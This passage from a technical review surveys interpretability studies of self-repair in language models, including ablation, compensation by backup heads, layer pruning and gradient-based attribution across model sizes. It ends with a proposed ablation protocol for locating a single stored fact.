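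Gupta and colleagues matched the damage in two ways. In the first, they ablated more and more heads in each model and interpolated to estimate what happens when the ablated heads lose 0.5 logits. In the second, they calibrated an ablation for each model on 1,000 prompts and applied it unchanged to 2,000 new prompts. Where removing whole heads missed the target, they scaled down the last head's output instead. The resulting losses ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 logits.

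The undamaged models have similar margins in favor of the right name (3.95 to 5.05 logits), so a fixed loss is a fairly constant proportion of the margin. A 0.5-logit loss, for example, is between 10% and 13% of it in every model.

### Name copying from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

The Pythia models suit this comparison because their developers trained them all on the same data in the same order. On the IOI task, Gupta and colleagues divide the effect of an ablation on the margin between the two names as follows:

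$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the deficit, the direct effect that the ablated heads lose. $R$ is release, the amount by which copy-suppression heads push the correct name down less after the ablation. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. $N$ is the effect of normalisation, and $H$ is the harm that reaches the output. Self-repair is $D - H$.

In the calibrated experiment, the figures for the 12-billion-parameter model are

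$$0.851 - 0.076 - 0.144 - 0.049 \approx 0.58$$

so about two thirds of the deficit reaches the output. For the 410-million-parameter model they are

$$0.797 - 0.583 - 0.161 - 0.120 = -0.067$$

The harm is negative, which means that the smaller model favours the right name slightly more after the ablation than before.

| Model | Deficit | Release | Other components | Normalisation | Harm | Share restored |
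|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

For a deficit of exactly 0.5 logits, the 410M model restores an estimated 0.55 logits, slightly more than it lost. The 12B model restores only about 0.12, so about 0.38 of the deficit reaches the output.

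In the table, compensation appears to drop in a single step as models get larger, rather than decline steadily. The three smaller models restore the whole loss or more, while the three larger ones restore between a third and a half of it. The study tested only one model of each size, and its confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The step could therefore be a real change at around 2 billion parameters, or it could partly reflect chance differences in training.

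### Why the smaller models restore more

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons, which apply to different models. The first is that small models have more suppression to release. Before any ablation, copy-suppression heads lower the correct name's margin by about 1.1 logits (25% of the margin) in the 410M model, but by only 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12B model.

The researchers suggest that small models need this suppression because they overshoot. They applied the model's final read-out step to the residual stream after each layer and measured the right name's lead over the repeated name. In the four smaller models, this lead rose above its final value and then fell back. In the two largest, it was greatest at the end. Overshoot and suppression also tended to develop together during training, but this is only a correlation. The overshoot disappears if one compares the right name with the average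 of all other tokens instead.

Release can explain the result for the 410M model but not the change between 1.4B and 2.8B. It was close to zero in the 1B and 1.4B models, where the other components restored nearly everything. The change comes from those components, whose net contribution fell from 0.75 to 0.18 logits.

The role of the copy-suppression heads in Pythia is also uncertain. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, report that these heads help on the same task by suppressing the wrong name. If so, weakening them would add to the harm. The two findings may not concern the same heads, because Tigges and colleagues scored heads within circuits found by an automated search, while Gupta and colleagues chose the two heads in each model whose weights best fitted copy suppression. The total repair is more certain than the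 explanation for it, because it does not depend on which heads count as copy-suppression heads, provided that the ablated heads stay the same.

### More heads respond in larger models

Larger models restore less of the loss, but more of their heads take part. For each model, Gupta and colleagues found the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of the positive response. They then prevented those heads from responding by fixing their outputs to the values from the intact run.

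| Model | Retrieval heads | Responding heads | Extra harm if they cannot respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 98 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 1B | 27 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 105 | 14 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 283 | 19 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 266 | 32 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 389 | 34 | 0.30 |

The number of responding heads rises from 1 in the 1B model to 34 in the 12B model, but so does the number of heads that retrieve the name in the first place. The ratio of responding heads to retrieving heads is between 4% and 13%, with no clear trend. Larger models may have more responding heads simply because they have more heads for every job.

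Preventing the responses still adds 0.30 logits of harm in the largest model (12B), although the net change across all the surviving heads outside the copy-suppression group was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads raise the right name's margin while others lower it, so the changes partly cancel. They have not tested whether this explains the difference between small and large models.

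Their data also allow another interpretation, in which larger models compensate at least as much as smaller ones, but ablation causes more knock-on damage in them. When the researchers held both the responding heads and the copy-suppression heads fixed, the harm in the three largest models exceeded the ablated heads' direct contribution. In the 2.8B model, the harm was 1.77 logits, twice the direct contribution of 0.89. Letting the responding and copy-suppression heads change reduced the harm to 0.48, so they compensated for about 1.29 logits. The self-repair formula gives only 0.41 because it subtracts the knock-on damage from the compensation.

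In the 1B model, one compensating response can replace another. The surviving heads outside the copy-suppression group add 1.11 logits after the ablation, but preventing the main responder from changing adds only 0.10 to the harm. Preventing the copy-suppression heads from responding as well adds another 0.94. These heads hardly respond to the original ablation, so they apparently start to compensate only when the main responder is held fixed.

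### Checks in OPT and with compressed weights

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in OPT, another family of open models, at four sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share of the deficit that remained after release grew with each increase in size. In the 6.7B model, the remaining deficit was slightly larger than the original, so the copy-suppression heads there increased it. This check covers only one term of the formula and does not show how much of the loss the rest of the model restored.

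In a fuller check, the researchers quantised retrieval heads, rounding their weights to 4 bits, and compared the harm to the output with the deficit in the heads' direct effect. In OPT, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%, though not steadily. Two of the Pythia models never reached the intended 0.5-logit deficit, so the damage was not fully matched across models.

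Pruning gave a less consistent result. The researchers removed half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model. Repair declined with model size when the removed half included many of the top retrieval heads, but fluctuated around zero with no steady trend when they chose the heads at random. Pruning on this scale probably also removes many of the heads that would have compensated.

### Self-repair in other models

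Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on general text in models from several families, ranging from about 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They do not report that it grows or shrinks with size. Self-repair varied so much between heads in the same model that a trend would be hard to see, and they did not match the damage between models. Their results are therefore compatible with a decline in larger models but offer little support for it.

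Combining figures from different studies into one trend is also risky, because differences in task and method may matter as much as a large difference in size. McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, compared with 32% for the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers on factual prompts, measured a single logit and left out normalisation.

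The largest model in this literature is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied only how it picks the letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions, and left how it retrieves the knowledge to later work.

Forty-five of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues measured the total effect of each of the 45 by replacing its output with its output on a question with a different answer. The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Compensation would produce this pattern. The researchers suspected backup behaviour in a related result but did not measure it, and they suggest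 other explanations for the mismatch, for instance that later components may reduce logits that are too high, or that mixing activations from two prompts may have had side effects.

This result also cannot be compared with results from smaller models on the same task. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so it had no working circuit to damage.

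### Circuit size

For each of four tasks, Tigges and colleagues searched Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. None required recalling a fact about a named subject.

The number of components in the circuit correlated with model size on every task, with coefficients from 0.6 to 0.9. The steps of the IOI algorithm stayed broadly the same, so larger models seem to use more components for similar steps. The extra components are not necessarily redundant, since each may contribute a small amount that the model needs. The search could also have missed redundant components, because it scored connections by the estimated effect of corrupting them one at a time.

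Circuits in larger models also changed less during training. In Pythia-160M, one head copied names for part of training and then abruptly stopped, and another head took over from the main head for continuing sequences. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they leave the question open.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that compensation develops because training sometimes breaks components. If components in larger models change roles less often, larger models might develop less compensation. That would fit the results for name copying, but nobody has tested the link.

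### Removing whole layers

Studies that remove a whole layer often find larger models more robust. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested three models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The models had to identify the emotion in short texts, some with explicit emotion words and others that only described a situation. Keeman zeroed the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time and counted the layer as critical if accuracy fell by more than 20%.

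| Model | Layers | Critical attention layers, emotion words | Critical MLP layers, emotion words | Critical attention layers, no emotion words | Critical MLP layers, no emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruct | 16 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama 1B, base | 16 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 32 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, base | 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma 9B, instruct | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
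| Gemma 9B, base | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The paper's text gives 13 critical attention layers for the 1B instruct model on texts without emotion words, but its table gives 12.)

The contrast is clear for texts without emotion words but much weaker for texts with them, where the instruct versions of Llama have four critical MLP layers at both sizes. Keeman concludes that larger models develop redundant pathways, in which other components make up for the loss of any one.

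The experiment does not establish that compensation grows with model size. Keeman did not measure each layer's direct effect, so the results cannot distinguish compensation from a layer that contributed little. One layer is about 6% of the 1B model's depth but 2% of Gemma's, so removing one does less damage to Gemma even without compensation. A larger model may also favour the right label by a wider margin, so that margin could shrink by as much as the small model's without changing the answer.

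Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) had the same difficulty on general text in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, although removing the first layer was catastrophic. Models with more layers were more robust.

GPT-2 models were also more robust than Pythia models. One possible reason is that GPT-2 XL has more layers than a Pythia model of similar size. It has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while Pythia-1.4B has 24, so each layer of GPT-2 XL contains roughly half as many parameters. Lad and colleagues mention this difference and GPT-2's use of dropout, but they could not determine which was responsible.

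The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers and tested models on mathematics, coding and summarisation. Removing certain layers caused sharp drops in mathematics and coding, and the location of those layers differed between model families. Summarisation remained largely stable. A count of critical layers from one task is therefore of little use for predicting the count on another.

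### Removing many layers

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They usually chose the block whose input and output were most alike, and in some experiments they briefly retrained the model to repair the mismatch caused by the removal. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that requires a lot of general knowledge.

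As layers were removed, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and around 20% in the Qwen models. Larger and deeper models tended to tolerate more removal, but the differences between families were larger than the differences within Llama-2.

Comparisons between models can also depend on whether the layers a model can lose are measured as a count or as a proportion of its depth. If an 80-layer model and a 32-layer model can each lose half their layers, the deeper model can lose 40 and the shallower one 16. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared eight models and found that the number of layers a model could lose correlated strongly with the paper's measure of effective depth, but the correlation was less robust for the proportion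 of layers.

Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for why larger models tolerate pruning better. Deeper models may have more layers to spare, or smaller models may have had more training relative to their size, leaving fewer parameters redundant. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits the second explanation. As the researchers removed parameters, the performance of newer, more efficient small models such as LLaMA-3.2-3B declined faster at first than that of older, larger ones such as OPT-13B.

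All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 730 tokens per parameter for the 410M model and 25 for the 12B model. If heavy training uses up redundancy, the 12B model should have had the most redundancy left, yet it restored one of the smallest shares of the loss. Having more spare parameters may therefore not make a model better at self-repair.

### Whether any of this applies to recalled facts

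No study appears to have measured self-repair of factual recall across model sizes. Gupta and colleagues studied copying, Keeman studied emotion classification, and Lieberum and colleagues studied the choice of a letter. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation on factual prompts, but in only one model.

The closest evidence at several model sizes comes from pruning. In *Pruning Laws*, larger models such as OPT-30B and LLaMA-13B kept their performance over a wider range of pruning, and factual recall disappeared more abruptly than general language ability. Gromov and colleagues also tested knowledge, using MMLU. But neither study measured how the remaining components responded. If a model keeps its knowledge after its deep layers are removed, other layers might hold copies of that knowledge, or the deep layers might never have held it. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers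 play a critical role in storing knowledge.

The decline in compensation for name copying may not carry over to facts, because copy suppression supplied most of the repair in the 410M model but probably plays little part in factual recall. Compensation in factual recall is more likely to come from the response of other heads. The results do not measure how many MLP layers store a fact.

A comparison of model sizes on factual recall would have to match the facts tested as well as the damage done by ablation. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references improves with model size and with how often a topic appears in the training data. Larger models mainly gain the rarer facts. Researchers usually keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, so a larger model's test set would contain more rare facts. If models have fewer routes to rare facts, the larger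 model would seem to compensate less even if it compensated equally well for any given fact.

Using only facts that every model knows would avoid this, but it would leave mostly well-known facts, on which the larger models may also be more confident. Causal tracing has a related problem, because the same corruption damages some models more than others. Dividing each effect by the size of the damage, as Park and Jo did, only partly helps, because the share a model can recover may depend on that size. Their four models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the differences they found are not evidence about model size.

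## Methods that allow for compensation

Researchers can limit compensation by holding later components fixed, or by disabling the alternatives to the ablated component as well.

### Freezing later components and normalisation

Freezing every later component at its output from the intact run while ablating an earlier one gives the direct effect of the ablation. If only one later component, B, is frozen, the answer's logit falls further than it does when B can respond, and the extra drop shows how much of the repair depended on B's response.

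However, a large fall does not show that B is a backup. After removing the name movers in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues froze several sets of eight heads. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based method reduced the margin by 1.36 logits, more than twice as much as freezing the eight known backups, even though the two sets had no heads in common. Another drawback is that a frozen eraser keeps cancelling a signal that is no longer there.

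Normalisation needs separate treatment because it is not a component with its own output. Gong and colleagues recorded the scale at every normalisation step of the intact run and reused those values after the ablation. This removes repair by rescaling but leaves all other compensation in place.

Path patching is more selective. The researcher gives B the ablated version of A's output, while every other component still receives the original. The change in the answer measures the effect of the connection from A to B, although components after B can still compensate. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that testing every connection this way takes one run per connection, and large models have billions of connections.

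### Ablating several components together

If B can replace A, ablating both should do more damage than the two separate ablations suggest. The excess is their interaction:

$$I_{AB} = \text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B)$$

If A and B back each other up perfectly, removing either one alone causes no loss, but removing both might cause a loss of 2, so the interaction is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2. If A and B are consecutive steps of one process, removing either might already cause a loss of 2 and removing both would cause no more, so the interaction is 2 − (2 + 2) = −2.

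Ablating many components together requires a control, since it might do extra damage just by disrupting the model more. Gong and colleagues found that the losses from ablating random heads were roughly additive, unlike those from ablating the name movers and their backups. The main limitation of this method is the large number of possible sets of components.

### Combining ablation with restoration

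Chen and colleagues search for a circuit using both ablation and restoration. They label a connection AND if only ablation finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do.

The labels were checked by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing one changed the output about as much as removing two. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For ADDER connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one.

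The labels are reliable only if both searches are equally strict. If the ablation search keeps far more connections than the other search, some ADDER connections will appear only in its results and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore make both searches return about the same number of connections.

On three tasks, removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by ablation alone, but the combined circuit was no better at reproducing the model's behaviour. Neither search can find a backup that is idle in the clean run.

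### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, is designed to find such backups. The researcher first names a set of main components, $S$. The method then measures how much more another component, $u$, matters once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - E(z_0 - z_u)$$

Here $z_0$ is the intact model's list of logits, and the subscripts $u$, $S$ and $S \cup u$ indicate which components the researcher has ablated. $E$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

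$$E(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. This is the variance of the change, weighted by those probabilities and averaged over prompts. It ignores a shift that affects all logits equally and gives little weight to very unlikely tokens.

Suppose a model gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 50% each. Ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.2 in the intact model, but by 2 once the name movers are ablated. $E$ rises from 0.01 to 1, so the head scores 0.99. An eraser would tend to score below zero, because ablating it has less effect when it has nothing left to cancel.

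The method takes fairly little compute. With 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it needs 284 runs per prompt, two for each head and two shared ones.

#### Why the intact model is not enough

To prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component, Gong and colleagues construct a model whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [q + (1-q)\,a_b]\,w$$

where $w$ is the change in logits that produces the answer, $q$ is 1 if the main components work and 0 if they don't, and $a_b$ is the backup's activation. A second component has activation $a_n$, which does not appear in the formula at all.

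In the intact model, $q$, $a_b$ and $a_n$ are all 1. The factor $(1-q)$ is zero, so changing $a_b$ has no effect on the output. The backup and the irrelevant component therefore have the same activation, gradient (zero) and ablation effect (zero), and any score calculated from these three quantities is equal for both. Once the main components are ablated, $q$ is 0 and the backup supplies all of $w$. Ablating the backup then removes the answer, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

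The proof shows only that such a model is possible. Backups in real models are rarely completely inactive, so measurements on the intact model may still contain some information about them.

#### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight known backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

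| Score | Model state measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

The best of the standard importance scores reaches 0.665, but the two other measurements on the intact model, in the last two rows, do about as well as conditional co-ablation. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores that treat each component separately and use its activation, gradient and ablation effect. The attention score also requires knowing in advance what a name mover does.

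The ranking is less accurate near the top, where four of the first eight heads are not on the original list, though some of these four may be real backups missing from that list.

Several controls support the method:

- Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage and output change they caused. Using these as $S$ gave an average AUC of only about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage.
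- All eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers alone, the AUC was still 0.909.
- Freezing the normalisation scale raised the AUC to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth in effect, while the average growth of the other heads became negative.
- Naming only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to all three lowered it to 0.74.

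#### Other mechanisms and models

Backups are known for only one task in one model. To test more broadly, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads in turn (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), using three prompt formats for each. They froze each remaining head to measure its contribution to the repair, then compared the resulting ranking of heads with that of conditional co-ablation on separate prompts.

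The rankings correlated in the expected direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123. The mean was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much each head repairs, even on the task where it recovers the known backups well. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since freezing most single heads probably changes little.

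They also removed the four strongest induction heads from eight other models, then removed ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. Removing these ten did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads instead. The average was 6.70 times, but choosing heads with a gradient-based score from the intact model gave 6.86, so the extra runs needed for conditional co-ablation did not clearly help.

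Having to name $S$ in advance is a serious limitation for factual recall. If compensation hides the main components too, a researcher has to find them another way, for example from their direct effects. The main tests also cover only attention heads, whereas the main candidates for storing facts are MLP layers.

### Replacement values close to normal activations

Because unusual replacement values can disrupt later components, Gong and colleagues repeated their test with mean and resample ablation, and with random values that had the same mean and spread as the head's real outputs.

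| | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Ordinary ablation's AUC was 0.15 higher with mean replacement than with zero replacement. This puts it above the best gradient-based score, 0.665, which Gong and colleagues calculated for zero ablation. Part of conditional co-ablation's advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from using zero ablation, but a gap of 0.22 remains with mean replacement.

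When the replacement values were random or resampled, one replacement was drawn per head and used both before and after the name movers were removed. Otherwise, a difference between two draws could look like a change in the head's importance. More natural replacements reduce side effects but don't prevent compensation, because a real backup will also respond when a head's output is replaced with a realistic value.

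### Corrections to gradient-based estimates

Ablating every small component separately can be impractical because there are so many: on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass to calculate gradients. For each component, it multiplies the planned change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

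In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two reasons why this estimate can miss important components. The first is saturated attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a tiny change to its input has almost no effect, although a large change might redirect it. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the computation after them.

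The second reason is cancellation, which compensation can cause. Suppose a component directly adds 1.00 to the logit and later components subtract 0.90 in response, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the response by 10%, giving 0.99, the estimated total effect is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Their correction, GradDrop, works as follows:

1. Block the gradient through one layer, as if that layer could not respond.
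2. Estimate every component's effect from the remaining gradient.
3. Repeat for each layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

This takes one extra backward pass per layer. In a test on Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranking of three MLP neurons that the basic method had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with indirect effects cancelling most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

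GradDrop does not solve the problem that compensation poses for locating facts, because Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the total effect of changing it. They recommend checking the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. Patching a fully compensated component would show no total effect, even if GradDrop had ranked it highly.

#### Redundancy inside one attention head

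Edin and colleagues describe a form of self-repair within a single head. Suppose the head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information, each with value 1, and ignores a third with value 0. Its output is 1. Suppressing attention to the first token moves that attention to the second, so the output stays at 1 unless both are suppressed.

The gradient has the same weakness. If $a_j$ is the head's attention score for token $j$ before the softmax, $s_j$ the resulting attention weight and $g_j$ the sensitivity of the answer's logit to that weight, then

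$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

When the tokens that receive attention are interchangeable, $g_j$ and $g_k$ are equal and the gradient is close to zero. In factual recall, this could happen if two tokens of a subject's name carry the same attribute. The model could then read the attribute from either token, although it may store it in only one place.

Edin and colleagues spread the attention weights more evenly during the backward pass, so that tokens with different information enter the sum and the gradient no longer vanishes. They also hold the normalisation scale fixed and correct for the double counting that occurs when two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. In their example, the ordinary estimate of the effect of removing an input is 360, twice the true effect of 180.

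The combined method had the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark measures how well circuits reproduce a model's behaviour, which does not require finding every redundant route.

#### When gradients and single ablations disagree

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient scores with ablation effects in transformers on two algorithmic tasks, using up to ten random seeds. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence but 0.27 for sorting one, and −0.18 in the worst individual case. Some early components had high gradient scores, but removing them separately had little effect. Removing some late components with low scores reduced accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by 36.4% on average.

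Ablating the early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from ablating them separately. Ye treats these components as overrated, but their gradients may partly reflect their importance as a group. Single ablations are a poor standard for judging gradients when components are redundant.

### Searching for a set of components

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) search directly for the group of components whose joint ablation has the largest effect. They call the method causal tracing, but it inserts values from a corrupted run into a clean one, which counts as ablation in this report.

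Building groups one component at a time quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 9,216 MLP units if each entry of a layer's output vector counts as one unit. Selecting 5% of them by repeatedly adding the most damaging remaining unit would take about 4.1 million ablations per prompt.

Instead, they give each unit a dial $m_i$ between 0 (clean) and 1 (corrupted):

$$\bar h_i = (1-m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\,h'_i$$

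Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the unit would output in the current run and $h'_i$ is its corrupted value. All dials start at 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts them to increase the damage, while penalties favour small groups and push each dial towards 0 or 1. Starting at 0.5 probably helps reveal redundancy, because the alternatives to each unit are already partly disabled.

The researchers tested the method on 200 CounterFact prompts, adding noise to create the corrupted run. For GPT-2 small, they compared it with choosing the units that individually did the most damage and with taking the best of 1,000 random groups.

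| Maximum share of units | Best random group | Best separate units | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.9 | 27.5 | 756 |
| 5% | 13.8 | 66.0 | 1,790 |
| 10% | 239 | 108 | 8,376 |
| 15% | 122 | 197 | 21,156 |
| Hours needed | 4.0 | 32.4 | 0.13 |

The paper defines the score for facts as the fall in the answer's probability, which cannot exceed 1. Reported values do exceed 1, so they must use another scale, and only the comparison between methods is informative. At 10%, the best random group did more damage than the units that were most damaging when ablated separately, so the effects of ablating units separately are a poor guide to the effect of ablating them together.

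As with single ablations, the units whose removal damages recall most do not necessarily store facts. Gradient descent can also miss the best group, and one group chosen for 200 facts gives little information about any single fact.

### A search that found no compact backup

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup circuit and did not find one. They studied how models distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. For example, a word for a person is more likely to follow "The bridge was inspected by the", while a word for a thing or event is more likely to follow "The bridge was flooded by the".

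In each of four models, researchers found the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between clean and corrupted prompts when they restored its connections in a corrupted run. They then deleted the circuit and searched the rest of the model for another. In a second test, they deleted only the circuit's 20 most important connections.

| Model | Original circuit | Best circuit after deleting the original | Best circuit after deleting 20 connections |
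|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 0.02% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 86% | 0.003% | 1.6% |

Punzo and colleagues say this does not rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might appear only with a different measure or dataset, or it might consist of a much larger set of connections.

The location of the deleted connections is another reason for caution. One of the most important ran from the input to the first MLP layer. If a backup also depends on that connection, deleting it would disable both the backup and the main circuit. The result is therefore better evidence against a fully separate route than against a second component that uses the same route further along. It also concerns a general distinction between kinds of nouns rather than a stored fact about a named subject.

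### A protocol for one fact

These methods can be combined to test a single fact, although no study appears to have done so. For example, a test could use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" in a model with 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, and measure the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". Ablation would replace an output with its average over 20 versions of the prompt, each naming a different landmark with the same number of tokens as "Space Needle".

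1. Run the prompt and the 20 versions with other landmarks, including the Eiffel Tower. Calculate each layer's direct effect in the original run, and call the attention layer with the largest one A. (21 runs)
2. Ablate A at the final token, first normally and then with the normalisation scale frozen. (2 runs)
3. Ablate each of the other 63 layers at the final token, once with A intact and once with A ablated. Call the later layer whose removal becomes most harmful B. (126 runs)
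4. Ablate A with B frozen at its intact output. As a control, freeze each of five random later layers instead. (6 runs)
5. Divide the MLP layers at the subject's tokens into eight blocks of four. Ablate each block and each of the 28 pairs, then restore each block alone in the Eiffel Tower run. (44 runs)
6. Ablate all eight blocks, with and without B. Repeat with the first block left intact, since the model may need it to combine "Space" and "Needle" into one name. (4 runs)

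This makes 203 runs, or 1,015 if repeated with five wordings of the prompt. Testing 1,024 individual heads instead of 32 attention layers would raise the total for one wording to 2,187. This is feasible, since Gong and colleagues' scan of 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

Steps 2 to 4 concern read-out:

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Ablating A costs its full direct effect | No net compensation for A |
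| It costs less, but the full amount with normalisation frozen | The repair came from rescaling |
| It costs less, and a later layer that opposed the answer now opposes it less | Release of erasure |
| It costs less, and freezing B removes more of the repair than freezing random layers | B helps to replace A, as a second reader or a second store |

Steps 5 and 6 concern storage:

| Result | Reading |
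|---|---|
| Ablating one block removes the margin, and restoring it brings most of the margin back | Recall depends mainly on that block, with no adequate copy elsewhere |
| Each block costs a little, and the losses add up | The contribution is spread over several blocks |
| Several blocks each remove the margin, but restoring any one does little | The blocks work together, and the test cannot show which one stores the fact |
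| No single block removes the margin, but a pair does, and restoring either brings it back | Two sufficient routes at the subject, and possibly two stores |
| The margin survives without all eight blocks, but not without B as well | B has its own store or reads one outside these blocks |
| The margin disappears without the eight blocks, even if the first is intact | If B replaced A in step 4, it was probably a second reader of the same store |
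| The margin disappears without all eight, but survives if the first is intact | Either the first block stores the fact, or a later store needs the name it assembles |

If the margin survives the removal of any two blocks but not of all eight, three or more blocks may be able to replace one another. Testing every set of three would take another 56 runs. If a result suggests a second store, the researcher should repeat the decisive ablations with outputs from individual landmarks, because an average over 20 landmarks may be unlike any output the model normally produces.
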